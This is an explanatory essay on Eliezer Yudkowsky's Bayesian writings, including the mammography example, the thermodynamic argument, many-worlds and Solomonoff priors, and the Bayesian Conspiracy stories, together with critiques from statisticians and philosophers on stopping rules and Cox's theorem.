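# Bayes' theorem as a creed: Yudkowsky's Sequences, the Bayesian Conspiracy stories and their critics

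## How Bayes' theorem became a law of thought, 2003 to early 2008

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, is a rule of probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The mathematics is beyond dispute. Bayesianism is the much larger claim that ideal reasoning, on any subject, consists of holding degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and updating them by this one theorem. Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences. Many statisticians use Bayesian methods without believing this larger claim.

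Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, brought the larger claim to a wide readership. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, several hundred blog posts on how to think, first on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Much of their doctrine comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1922–1998), whose *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* treats probability as an extension of logic. Jaynes held that a probability describes what someone knows, and that two people with the same information should assign the same probability. Yudkowsky adopted that view, along with the link Jaynes drew between knowledge and heat and much of his scorn for rival schools of statistics.

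### One positive mammogram

Yudkowsky began teaching Bayes' theorem before the Sequences, in a tutorial on his website called *An intuitive explanation of Bayes' theorem* (2003). In it he sets a problem about women aged forty who go for routine screening. Of these women, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

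Most doctors, Yudkowsky reports from studies going back to 1978, answer somewhere between 70% and 80%. Only about 15% of them get it right. The answer is easiest to see by counting. Take 10,000 women:

- 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive.
- 9,900 do not have cancer, and about 950 of those test positive.

That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80, or 7.8%, belong to women with cancer. When researchers gave doctors the problem as counts like these, 46% solved it.

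The 1% is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the 7.8% is the posterior, its probability afterwards. A quicker route to the same answer uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 80/9.6, or about 8.3. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 8.3 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12, which is again a probability of 7.8%. The doctors had mistaken the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

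Yudkowsky then varies the test's false positive rate. If 80% of healthy women also tested positive, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability of cancer after a positive result would stay at 1%, so the X-ray machine would be no more informative than a random number generator. If only one healthy woman in a million tested positive, a positive result would mean a 99.988% probability of cancer. Evidence is strong when it would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false.

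The tutorial has joke questions and answers between its calculations. One introduces the Bayesian Conspiracy, a shadowy group of scientists that controls grants and tenure. Yudkowsky later used the name in his fiction. The reply to another, about where priors originally come from, is "Never ask that question." His serious answer is that priors are right or wrong like anything else, and that an epidemiological survey can check the 1% prior for breast cancer. This works for breast cancer, but no one can survey a population of universes to learn what share of them obey general relativity, so a prior for a theory of physics has to come from somewhere else.

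### From tool to law

Yudkowsky knew the theorem before he became a Bayesian in his later sense. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, a look back signed "Eliezer2008", he recalls an argument over an old puzzle. A mathematician with two children mentions that at least one is a boy, and the problem is to find the probability that both are. Someone gave 1/3 as the orthodox answer, because ruling out two girls leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which is two boys. Yudkowsky answered 1/2, because a parent of two boys could only have mentioned a boy, while a parent of one of each was equally likely to mention the girl. The prior odds of two boys against one of each are 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, so the posterior odds are even.

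The other person objected that nobody can know how likely the mathematician was to say one thing or the other, so frequentists would leave that probability out. (Frequentists judge a statistical method by how often it would go wrong over repeated use.) Yudkowsky replied that leaving it out amounts to setting it at 1. He was right about the puzzle, but it is a poor argument against frequentism, because a frequentist who knew how the mathematician chose her words would also answer 1/2.

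At that stage, Yudkowsky writes, he still thought of the theorem as one neat device among the techniques he was collecting in the hope of building an artificial intelligence. Two things changed his mind. Psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were measuring human error against Bayes' theorem. In Jaynes's book, he also found "not an answer, but *the* answer": the same result kept emerging by different routes, and when others had run into a paradox, Jaynes would find the illegitimate step that produced it.

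The plans Yudkowsky had heard for making a powerful AI friendly to humans disagreed with one another, much as improvised statistical methods do. So he threw out his earlier designs and resolved to keep only what he could see to be the one correct way. This was a large inference to draw from a textbook, because nobody had shown that designing a mind is like solving a well-posed problem in probability, where the axioms and the given information fix a unique answer.

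*Beautiful Probability* claims that any method of reasoning from evidence works to the extent that it approximates the exact Bayesian calculation, and fails to the extent that it departs from it. The essay starts from Jaynes's complaint that two medical researchers with identical data may have to report different conclusions under orthodox rules. Yudkowsky writes that other statisticians think in terms of tools, while he thinks in terms of laws. His model is the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, which turns the largest possible share of heat into work for a given pair of hot and cold reservoirs. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the limit it sets applies to every car. Similarly, he applies the Bayesian standard even where the exact calculation is too long for any computer and people must approximate it, as is often the case.

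He uses linear regression as an example. Ordinary regression, which fits a straight line to data, gives the answer that a Bayesian would reach by assuming bell-curve errors and treating every slope as equally probable beforehand, even though the method appears to use no prior. Regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients and often predicts better, corresponds to a bell-curve prior that favours small ones. He relies on two arguments for the claim that probability is the only possible law: Cox's theorem, a proof that any measure of belief meeting certain conditions must behave like probability, and Dutch books, sets of bets that someone with inconsistent beliefs would accept and be sure to lose money on overall.

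The Carnot comparison is weaker than it looks because Carnot's limit depends on two temperatures, which anyone can measure, while the Bayesian limit depends partly on a prior. In the screening problem, someone who applies the theorem perfectly ends at 7.8% from a prior of 1%, but at 48% from a prior of 10%. A method's distance from the ideal therefore has no definite value until somebody settles the prior.

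Yudkowsky also writes that if another method beats the Bayesian calculation, it must be using knowledge that the calculation left out, and that once the prior includes this knowledge, the Bayesian answer will again be at least as good. This is reasonable as mathematics, but as an account of why methods succeed in practice, it means that no rival's success could count against it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a reply from a LessWrong reader, argues that statisticians have generally found techniques by looking for what works and only later proved them Bayesian or not. It adds that the non-Bayesian parts typically do no harm and sometimes help.

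### The argument from thermodynamics

In late February 2008 Yudkowsky went further and argued from physics, over three consecutive posts, that any mind that succeeds must be Bayesian in some part of its workings. The middle post, *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, appeared on 27 February.

It needs one definition. The entropy of a system, in information theory, is the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the system's state. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* Yudkowsky takes a system X with eight equally likely states, so 3 bits of entropy, and a system Y with four, so 2 bits. If they have nothing to do with each other, finding out both states takes five questions. Now suppose that X and Y are always both odd or both even. Learning that X is in state 5 leaves only states 1 and 3 open for Y, and four questions are enough. The question saved is the mutual information:

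I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit

where H stands for entropy. Mutual information is zero exactly when learning about one system leaves every credence about the other unchanged. Yudkowsky therefore treats mutual information and evidence as the same thing.

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* starts from Liouville's theorem, a result of classical mechanics. Each possible state of a closed system, meaning the position and momentum of every particle, can be represented as a point in an abstract space. Over time, a region of that space may change shape, but it keeps its volume. Four possible starting states therefore lead to four possible end states, never just one. A refrigerator can squeeze its contents from four possible states into one only if something outside spreads from one state into four.

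The next example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that cools warm gas without expending energy by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. An ignorant demon fails because inspecting the molecules generates entropy, but a demon that already holds a correct record of the gas can succeed. Suppose the demon and the gas each have four possible states, perfectly matched. Each has 2 bits of entropy and they share 2 bits of mutual information, so their joint entropy is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The demon can use its record to steer the gas into a single state. The joint entropy is still 2 bits, as Liouville's theorem requires, but the mutual information is gone, so on this account the demon cools the gas by using up its knowledge.

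Run the reasoning backwards, and a demon that acquired a correct record without touching the gas or doing any work could cool the gas for free and break the Second Law. So one physical thing cannot come to match another without interaction and work, and a brain is a physical thing. To form accurate beliefs, one has to look. (Many physicists charge the work to erasing the record afterwards rather than to making it. Yudkowsky calls the difference a matter of words.)

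In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky completes the argument with a mind that starts with no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 1,024. The mind must have met evidence in between, and Yudkowsky argues that it must have processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' theorem prescribes. He concludes that every mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian", as must every part of a thought process that helps it towards the truth.

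The physics shows that such a mind must have received information from the world, but not how the mind must have processed it. Three doctors might receive the same screening results. Dr Adams applies the theorem and puts the probability that the patient has the condition at 7.8% after a positive result and 0.2% after a negative one. Dr Brown puts it at 80% and 20%. Dr Clark reads the test backwards and takes a positive result for good news. Each doctor's opinion reveals exactly what the test result was, so all three opinions have the same mutual information with the patient's condition, about 0.02 bits. None of the doctors has violated the Second Law, even though Clark's opinion moves in the wrong direction every time. Mutual information doesn't even require credences, since a footprint has mutual information with a shoe.

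Yudkowsky's premise is that the mind arrives at *true* beliefs, which mutual information measures poorly. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, his sequel to the mammography tutorial, already contained a better measure. It scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so she maximizes the score she expects by reporting her honest credence. Yudkowsky also asks for calibration, meaning that about two in a hundred of the things a forecaster calls 98% certain should turn out false. Among the women with positive mammograms, Adams loses an average of 0.39 bits per patient and Brown loses 2.17. The gap between a forecast's expected score and the best attainable one measures exactly how far the forecast is from the correct posterior.

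A theorem does support the claim that methods work to the extent that they approximate Bayes, but it is about scoring forecasts and does not depend on thermodynamics. It identifies the best forecast here only because 1% is the known rate in a real population. Where nobody can check the prior, people who disagree about it will also disagree about which forecast was the best one to make.

A good score also doesn't show how anyone reached the answer. A clinic could arrive at 7.8% by counting that 80 of its last 1,030 positive patients had cancer, without using a prior or a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky would presumably call the count implicitly Bayesian. But then "Bayesian structure" means little more than a reliable way of getting from evidence to truth, and hardly any critic denies that minds need one. He partly concedes this when he writes that knowing *that* a form of thinking is Bayesian,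 without knowing *how*, gives you "nothing but a password".

Yudkowsky excludes logical and mathematical discovery from the argument, since a reversible computer could work out such truths using as little energy as one likes. The argument therefore doesn't cover most of mathematics, or the large part of ordinary thinking that consists of working out what one's evidence implies.

### Rules for everyday belief

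The practical advice in the Sequences is better supported, because it follows from the arithmetic of probability and doesn't depend on physics. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that people treat a low probability as a mere suggestion, insisting that nobody can *prove* their lottery ticket won't win. He answers that the rules governing probabilities are theorems, even though a probability is less than a certainty.

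*How Much Evidence Does It Take?* applies this to a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets, showing that the more possibilities there are, the more evidence it takes to single one out. In its example, a box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so a beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, or 2 bits of evidence. A losing ticket would set off ten such boxes less than once in a million tries, but there are so many tickets that about 125 losing ones would still pass the test. It takes fourteen boxes to bring the odds to 2 to 1 in a ticket's favour, and seventeen to bring them above 100 to 1.

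Another rule, from August 2007, is what Yudkowsky calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before you look, the average of the posteriors you might end up with must equal your prior:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

A woman about to be screened has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. She has a 10.3% chance of a positive result, which would raise that probability to 7.8%, and an 89.7% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.22%. Weighted by their chances, these contribute 0.8% and 0.2%, which add up to the 1% she started with. Nobody can therefore expect an experiment to raise their confidence on average. Someone nearly certain of a theory gains little confidence when its prediction comes true and loses a great deal when it fails. Yudkowsky's historical example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their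 accusers' reasoning. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because witches pretend to virtue. If either counts as evidence of guilt, the other must count as evidence of innocence.

It follows that if seeing something would make a belief more probable, not seeing it must make the belief less probable, if only slightly. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) gives the example of Earl Warren, later governor of California, who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a fifth column, a secret organisation, was waiting to act. Yudkowsky replies that a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but that an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no fifth column exists, so it should have made Warren less suspicious.

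A reader commenting on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* pointed out that there were at least three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation. In a made-up example, each possibility starts with a credence of one third, and the chance of a quiet winter is 95% with no saboteurs, 30% with scattered ones and 80% with a disciplined organisation. After a quiet winter, the credences are 46%, 15% and 39%. Warren would still have been wrong to feel more alarmed overall, since the credence in saboteurs of any kind has dropped from 67% to 54%. But the credence in a disciplined organisation has risen from 33% to 39%. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's rule, because actual sabotage would have cut that credence to 21%. The theorem applies only to the hypotheses someone has thought to list, and here the quiet winter counts in favour of a disciplined organisation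 only when that possibility is listed separately from scattered saboteurs.

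## Science against Bayes and the Bayesian Conspiracy stories, 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that Bayes' theorem and scientific method can give different answers, and that when they do, one should follow Bayes. His main example is from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. In *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, he explains that he chose physics because people can say formally which hypothesis is simplest there, while in healthcare or economics they may be unable to. He wanted a clear case ready for "when it came time to break your allegiance to Science".

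### One world or many

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by its wavefunction, a mathematical object that changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation. A wavefunction can cover several possibilities at once, such as different positions for an electron, but anyone who measures the electron's position finds it in one place. The theory gives the probability of each result very accurately, but physicists disagree about what happens to the possibilities that nobody sees.

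On the collapse view, measurement makes the wavefunction jump to a single result, and the other possibilities vanish. Textbooks usually teach a version of this as the Copenhagen interpretation. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation, in which the wavefunction never collapses. Schrödinger's equation governs the measuring device and the person reading it as well as the electron, so after the measurement there are two versions of that person, one who saw the electron here and one who saw it there. The two versions can't detect each other because a process called decoherence stops their branches of the wavefunction, the "worlds", from noticeably affecting one another.

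Yudkowsky starts from the fact that many-worlds and collapse theories both fit every experiment so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so the odds depend only on the prior. He uses the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs predictions and gives a program L bits long a prior probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability. Yudkowsky argues that a collapse program must contain the ordinary quantum equations plus additional code for the collapse. If that code took 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of many-worlds, and no experiment that both theories predict equally well could change them.

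As Yudkowsky describes the rules of science, a new theory has to make a new prediction, and scientists adopt it when an experiment confirms that prediction. Many-worlds makes no new testable prediction, so physicists keep the older view and wait. Yudkowsky stresses that they are following the rules correctly, and says the rules exist because people who trust whatever sounds reasonable without testing it will put angels into their theories. But he objects that when two theories make the same predictions, the rules favour whichever came first.

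Many people object that a theory with countless unseen worlds violates Occam's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Yudkowsky answers in *Decoherence is Simple* that the Solomonoff prior depends on the length of a theory's program, not the memory the program uses. A gram of hydrogen contains six hundred billion trillion atoms, and nobody thinks this makes chemistry improbable, though a theory with that many separate laws would be absurd. Similarly, a spaceship could travel so far away that, because the universe is expanding, its light could never reach us again. If Occam's razor meant minimising the number of objects, we should prefer the theory that the ship ceases to exist at that moment. Critics once used the razor to argue, wrongly, that certain smudges in the sky were not distant galaxies. This part of Yudkowsky's case is strong, because the number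 of worlds is not by itself a reason to think the theory improbable.

It is much less clear that the many-worlds program is shorter. Yudkowsky says that one could write out both programs and count the lines, but he does so in neither essay. A program in Solomonoff's scheme has to predict what an observer will record. A simulation of the whole wavefunction contains every result at once, so the program needs further code to pick out one observer's record and to give the possible results the right probabilities. Suppose an experiment has a one-third chance of result A and a two-thirds chance of result B. If both results happen, it is hard to say what the "one third" is a probability of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026) answers this by adding a postulate that an observer should set credences in proportion to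 the "measure of existence" of the worlds with each result. The entry describes this as the counterpart of one half of the collapse postulate. Some physicists and philosophers claim to derive the rule from Schrödinger's equation and principles of rational choice, and the entry cites a series of responses, most of them critical.

In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky asks why results don't all come out 50/50, but leaves the question open. It matters for his count because a program that chooses one branch at random, with the right probabilities, and then reports only what happens in that branch looks much like a collapse program.

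The length of a program also depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates this with strings of digits. In a natural language, a string of nothing but zeros has a shorter program than a string that switches from zeros to ones partway through. In a contrived language the order reverses, so someone who has seen only zeros would have reason to expect ones. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because all versions of the prior converge on the same predictions. That is a fair reply for ordinary forecasting, but not for choosing between theories that predict the same data, because no amount of data will correct a prior that began by favouring the wrong one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on the method, also criticises the idea that the method provides a foundation for Occam's razor. It contrasts this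 idea with the more usual Bayesian view that any justification for learning from experience is relative to a starting point, and that there is therefore no universal prior.

### Pigliucci's objections

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, spent about an hour on three of Yudkowsky's posts and found no argument in them. He considers Bayesianism a rather good model of how science works, so the claim that the two conflict surprised him. He wrote that neither interpretation of quantum mechanics can win on Bayesian grounds, "because the data doesn't help to move the priors". He added that simplicity and beauty are not evidence and have often favoured the wrong theory in the history of physics.

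The first of these objections fails. If the data can't move the priors, a Bayesian still has those priors, and they need not be equal. A commenter on the post compared the hypothesis that humans evolved with the hypothesis that humans evolved and a god then gave them undetectable souls. No observation separates the two, but the second must have a lower prior because it includes the first and adds something. Pigliucci, who had just written that simplicity should not alter the priors, called this a good point but replied that Yudkowsky still had to show that many-worlds is the simpler theory.

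This reply is his best argument. The example about souls relies on the theorem that "X and Y" can never be more probable than X alone. But a collapse theory denies that the other branches survive, so it is a rival to many-worlds, not many-worlds with a detail added. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Decoherence is Simple* that the theorem does not apply directly to rivals. He therefore needs the Solomonoff prior, so its dependence on a choice of language is a serious problem for him.

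The historical objection is weaker, because simpler theories could be more probable overall and still often be false. Another commenter compared the objection to citing smokers who live to a great age. But the objection does affect how confident anyone should be. Yudkowsky calls belief in a single world "insanity", while one commenter who favoured many-worlds thought the theory only slightly simpler than its rival and so was only slightly convinced.

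The comments also contain a good counterexample to Yudkowsky's picture of science. Einstein's special relativity made the same predictions as an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz, which assumed an invisible medium called the ether. Most leading physicists soon preferred Einstein's theory because it was simpler. If scientists already weigh simplicity, Yudkowsky is objecting to a strict version of the rules that they don't always follow. He might accept that, since he says he is describing how science is supposed to work, not how it does.

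Physicists would not necessarily be waiting forever, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that collapse should have detectable effects if someone could completely undo a measurement, including the changes in the detector. The two theories therefore make different predictions, and although the technology to test them is far beyond anything in sight, a result could one day outweigh either side's prior.

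### Where physicists and philosophers stand

Many-worlds remains a minority view. In a 2016 poll of 149 physicists, 39% chose Copenhagen and 6% many-worlds (*Has Anything Changed?*, 2025). In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 replies. Of those who replied, 36% preferred Copenhagen, 15% many-worlds and 17% theories in which quantum mechanics describes only what people know (Scientific American, *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*). Afshordi, Halper and colleagues found 35.7% for Copenhagen and 11% for many-worlds among 1,675 respondents, though theirs was an open online poll (*Big Mysteries Survey*, 2026). Philosophers who answered a similar question in 2020 were more evenly divided: 22% accepted or leaned towards theories with hidden variables, 19% many-worlds and 17% collapse.

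The *Nature* survey partly supports Yudkowsky. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and support for Copenhagen was lower, at 20%, among those who had done research on the foundations of the subject. But the survey also suggests that he argued against a view most Copenhagen supporters don't hold. Of the respondents who favoured Copenhagen, 63% took the wavefunction to be information about the probabilities of results, and only 29% took it to be something real. For most of them, then, collapse is a change in what someone knows. Neither an argument against physical collapse nor a count of the code needed to simulate it applies to that position.

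Yudkowsky did tell his readers that other views existed. The blogger Scott Alexander, defending him in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), quotes a warning from the start of the quantum posts, in which Yudkowsky says he takes a realist view of quantum mechanics and calls it "probably the majority view among theoretical physicists". In the *Nature* survey, which covered experimenters as well as theorists, 36% said the wavefunction was real, 47% called it a useful tool and 8% called it a description of subjective beliefs.

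### Robes, secrets and a probability puzzle

Yudkowsky made the same case against scientific method in fiction. His stories are set in a future where secret societies guard knowledge. One of them is the Bayesian Conspiracy, a name he had first used for a joke in his 2003 tutorial. Its members are called beisutsukai. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Beisutsukai*, the word combines a Japanese rendering of "Bayes" with the Japanese for "user". Most of the stories follow Brennan, a young recruit, and his teacher Jeffreyssai.

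Yudkowsky explains the secrecy in an essay, *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*. Social psychologists have found that people value what seems scarce, especially information. Yudkowsky writes that because anyone may study science, people assume it can't be important and join cults that hide their teachings. He argues that people would find learning about natural selection thrilling if it cost $2,000 and involved torches, masks and the sacrifice of an ox. He offers no evidence that more people would learn it.

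*Initiation Ceremony*, published in March 2008, puts this into practice. Brennan follows a robed guide down 256 steps to a mirrored hall full of hooded figures. The guide tells him that three-quarters of the people in the room are women, and that three-quarters of the women and half of the men belong to the Heresy of Virtue. The guide then asks him for the probability that the guide is a man, if the guide belongs to the Heresy too.

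Imagine sixteen people:

- 12 are women, and 9 of them are Virtuists.
- 4 are men, and 2 of them are Virtuists.

That makes eleven Virtuists, two of whom are men, so the probability is 2/11, or about 18%. The odds form gives the same result. The prior odds of man to woman are 1 to 3, and the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, so the posterior odds are 2 to 9. The probability is 2 divided by the total, which is 11. It is easy to divide by 9 instead and answer 22%, but that is the ratio of male to female Virtuists.

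Brennan answers correctly. The guide then tells him that the answer is one-sixth, the crowd laughs, and someone whispers to him to go along with it. He works through the sum aloud and repeats his answer. He adds, sensibly, that he doubts what the guide has told him, since the figures are suspiciously neat and the room holds an odd number of people, which can't be divided into quarters. The puzzle mainly tests whether he will give up a correct calculation under social pressure, and he passes. It also tests mental arithmetic, so a careful thinker who needed pen and paper might do badly.

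### Physics in a month

*The Failures of Eld Science* returns to many-worlds. Jeffreyssai asks his students why the physicists of the past, including Einstein and Schrödinger, missed the right account of quantum mechanics for over thirty years. His own answer is that they thought thirty years was an acceptable time to take. He asks Brennan whether a major problem could take one month if the necessary evidence is already available. Brennan thinks this unrealistic, so they work it out. Thirty days of sixteen waking hours contain 28,800 minutes, enough for 5,760 original thoughts at five minutes each, which is surely more than any problem needs.

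Brennan asks whether anyone can really think at that rate. Jeffreyssai admits they can't, but says no single problem needs 5,760 insights either. The calculation is a useful jolt to anyone who has spent a year avoiding a hard question. It is worthless as an estimate, because it assumes that people produce insights at a steady rate and leaves out wrong turns and the time it takes to discover them. It also depends heavily on the evidence already being in. Yudkowsky believed this was true of many-worlds, but in most of science, people spend much of their time getting the evidence.

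Brennan has a better idea later in the story. Scientists in the past published every solution at once, so their students never got to practise on a deep problem whose answer someone already knew. They learned to use existing theories, and had little experience of handling confusion when quantum mechanics confused them. This second argument for secrecy is more interesting than the appeal of robes, because a society that hides its answers can set the same problems again as exercises. But a teacher could do much the same without a conspiracy, using any discovery the students haven't yet read about.

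In *Class Project*, Jeffreyssai sets such an exercise. He complains that Einstein's ten years on general relativity were "Too slow!" and gives five students one month to find the correct theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. They write down ideas separately before discussing them, and hold back criticism until everyone has spoken. One proposes getting rid of infinities, another removing time from the equations. Brennan can only ask why the energy in quantum mechanics should be the same quantity as the energy that curves space. The story ends when one of them says "I have an idea…", without revealing whether a month was enough. In a later story, *Final Words*, the students have learned nearly everything they believe the masters know, and look forward to "the real secrets".

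Yudkowsky did not mean all of this literally. In "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", he says he isn't seriously proposing to classify science, "At least, not at the moment". He also warns readers against any organisation with robes and masks that won't show them its data. Jeffreyssai, whose colleagues accuse him of tearing apart his students' souls, is partly a comic figure. But the complaint about speed was serious. In a passage about academic philosophy that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky writes in his own voice that if philosophers still consider a certain debate open, then "as Jeffreyssai says: Too slow!" He also used the idea of very fast reasoning from little evidence in "That Alien Message", a story about artificial intelligence.

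### Training real people

The nearest thing to a real school of this kind is the Center for Applied Rationality, which people from Yudkowsky's circle founded in Berkeley, California, in 2012. Its workshops last several days and deal more with planning, habits and noticing one's own doubts than with calculations using Bayes' theorem. The Center surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year later, and in 2015 it reported improvements in their well-being and in how they worked. These results are weak evidence that the teaching worked, because the survey had no control group, participants rated themselves, and people who sign up for such a workshop are often trying to change their lives anyway.

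The Good Judgment Project provides much better evidence. Its leaders, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better.

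Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 11% relative to the untrained group in each of the four years. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. The gain is modest but impressive for an hour's work, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything but the training. The course taught several things, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from Bayesian updating. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy.

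Forecasting questions have a definite answer within months, and people might not use such training without a reminder. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether people would use training unprompted, with a course against confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. Graduate students took the course either before or after an apparently unrelated business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who took the course first were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmation bias would favour.

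## Objections from statisticians and philosophers, 2010 to 2026

### Two researchers with the same data

Yudkowsky opens *Beautiful Probability* with an example from Jaynes's 1990 paper *Probability Theory as Logic*. Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals, and each reports 70 cures in 100 patients. One had decided in advance to stop after 100 patients. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%, however many patients that took.

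A frequentist asks how often the researcher's method would give a result at least this good if the treatment cured only 60% of patients. For the researcher who fixed the number of patients at 100, the answer is about 2.5%, below the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance. For the other researcher, the answer depends on when else he might have stopped, and it can easily be above 5% even though his data are the same.

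A Bayesian compares a cure rate of 70% with a cure rate of 60%:

(0.7/0.6)^70 × (0.3/0.4)^30 ≈ 8.7

This likelihood ratio is the same in both hospitals. The stopping rule affects how many orders of cures and failures could have produced the result, but that number is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio. Yudkowsky concludes that a researcher's private thoughts can't change what the patients' recoveries show about the treatment. Jaynes imagines a dozen physicists who agree to end an experiment, each for a different private reason. If frequentists were right, each physicist would have to publish a different conclusion.

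Frequentists answer that the second researcher's method is much more likely to give a false alarm. For measurements that follow a bell curve, someone who applies the usual 5% test after each of 100 observations will get a false alarm about 37% of the time. Someone who never gives up is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. *A Look Inside a Frequentist*, a LessWrong post, likens the second researcher's report to 99 failed experiments followed by one that worked. Frequentists therefore demand stronger results from anyone who tests the data repeatedly.

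Bayesians reply with a theorem. Suppose the true cure rate is 60% and the researcher recalculates the likelihood ratio after each patient. A cure multiplies it by 7/6 and a failure multiplies it by 3/4. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that she starts with $1. The chance that she ever reaches $8.70 is at most 1/8.7, about 11.5%, because otherwise she could quit at that point and expect to leave with more than she brought. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents alongside a general theorem about stopping fair games. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a practical version that lets researchers check the data after every observation without setting a maximum number of observations in advance.

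So a determined researcher can't lead a Bayesian to whatever conclusion he likes. But according to *vae's Shortform*, a statistician's summary of Yudkowsky's claims, Yudkowsky once called the misdeeds that significance tests guard against "just flatly mathematically impossible" for people who report likelihoods. This is too strong, because conservation of expected evidence limits only the average change in belief. A researcher can still arrange a good chance of a small rise by accepting a small chance of a large fall. If he stops as soon as the ratio reaches 2, he will succeed a little less than half the time even when the treatment cures only 60% of patients.

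The guarantee also requires him to choose the 70% rate before seeing the data. If he compares 60% with whichever rate fits best so far, he can push the ratio as high as he likes, given enough patients. A Bayesian who has no particular rate in mind has to average over a prior instead. If every cure rate from 60% to 100% was equally probable beforehand, the same 70 cures give a ratio of only 2.4. *Safe Testing* (2019) adds that some standard Bayesian tests don't permit early stopping even by Bayesian standards, because their priors depend on the planned number of patients.

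A commenter on *A Look Inside a Frequentist* worried that nobody will hear about the second researcher's failures if he publishes only when he gets the result he wants. The ratio for the finished trial is still 8.7, but a reader who knows that twenty such trials began and only three were reported should count the seventeen unreported trials as evidence against the treatment. Jaynes and Yudkowsky are right about what a complete set of data shows. But a hospital has to choose a design before a trial starts, and to do that it needs to know how often each design would mislead it. Bayesians can use Ville's inequality to answer that frequentist question.

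### What the theorems prove

The theorems behind Yudkowsky's talk of laws all need assumptions. Cox's theorem assumes that belief in any statement is a single number, that belief in "not P" depends only on belief in P, and that belief in "P and Q" depends only on belief in Q and belief in P given Q. Beliefs that meet these conditions are supposed to follow the rules of probability, possibly after a change of scale.

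The proof needs further assumptions, which Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, finds strong and arguably unnatural. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that many correct proofs don't even cover the roll of two dice. Those proofs require enough statements for degrees of belief to come arbitrarily close to any number on the scale, and two dice have only 36 outcomes. Terenin and Draper fill the gap with an axiom about repeated events. More importantly, the theorem determines only how a person's credences should fit together, not what they should be.

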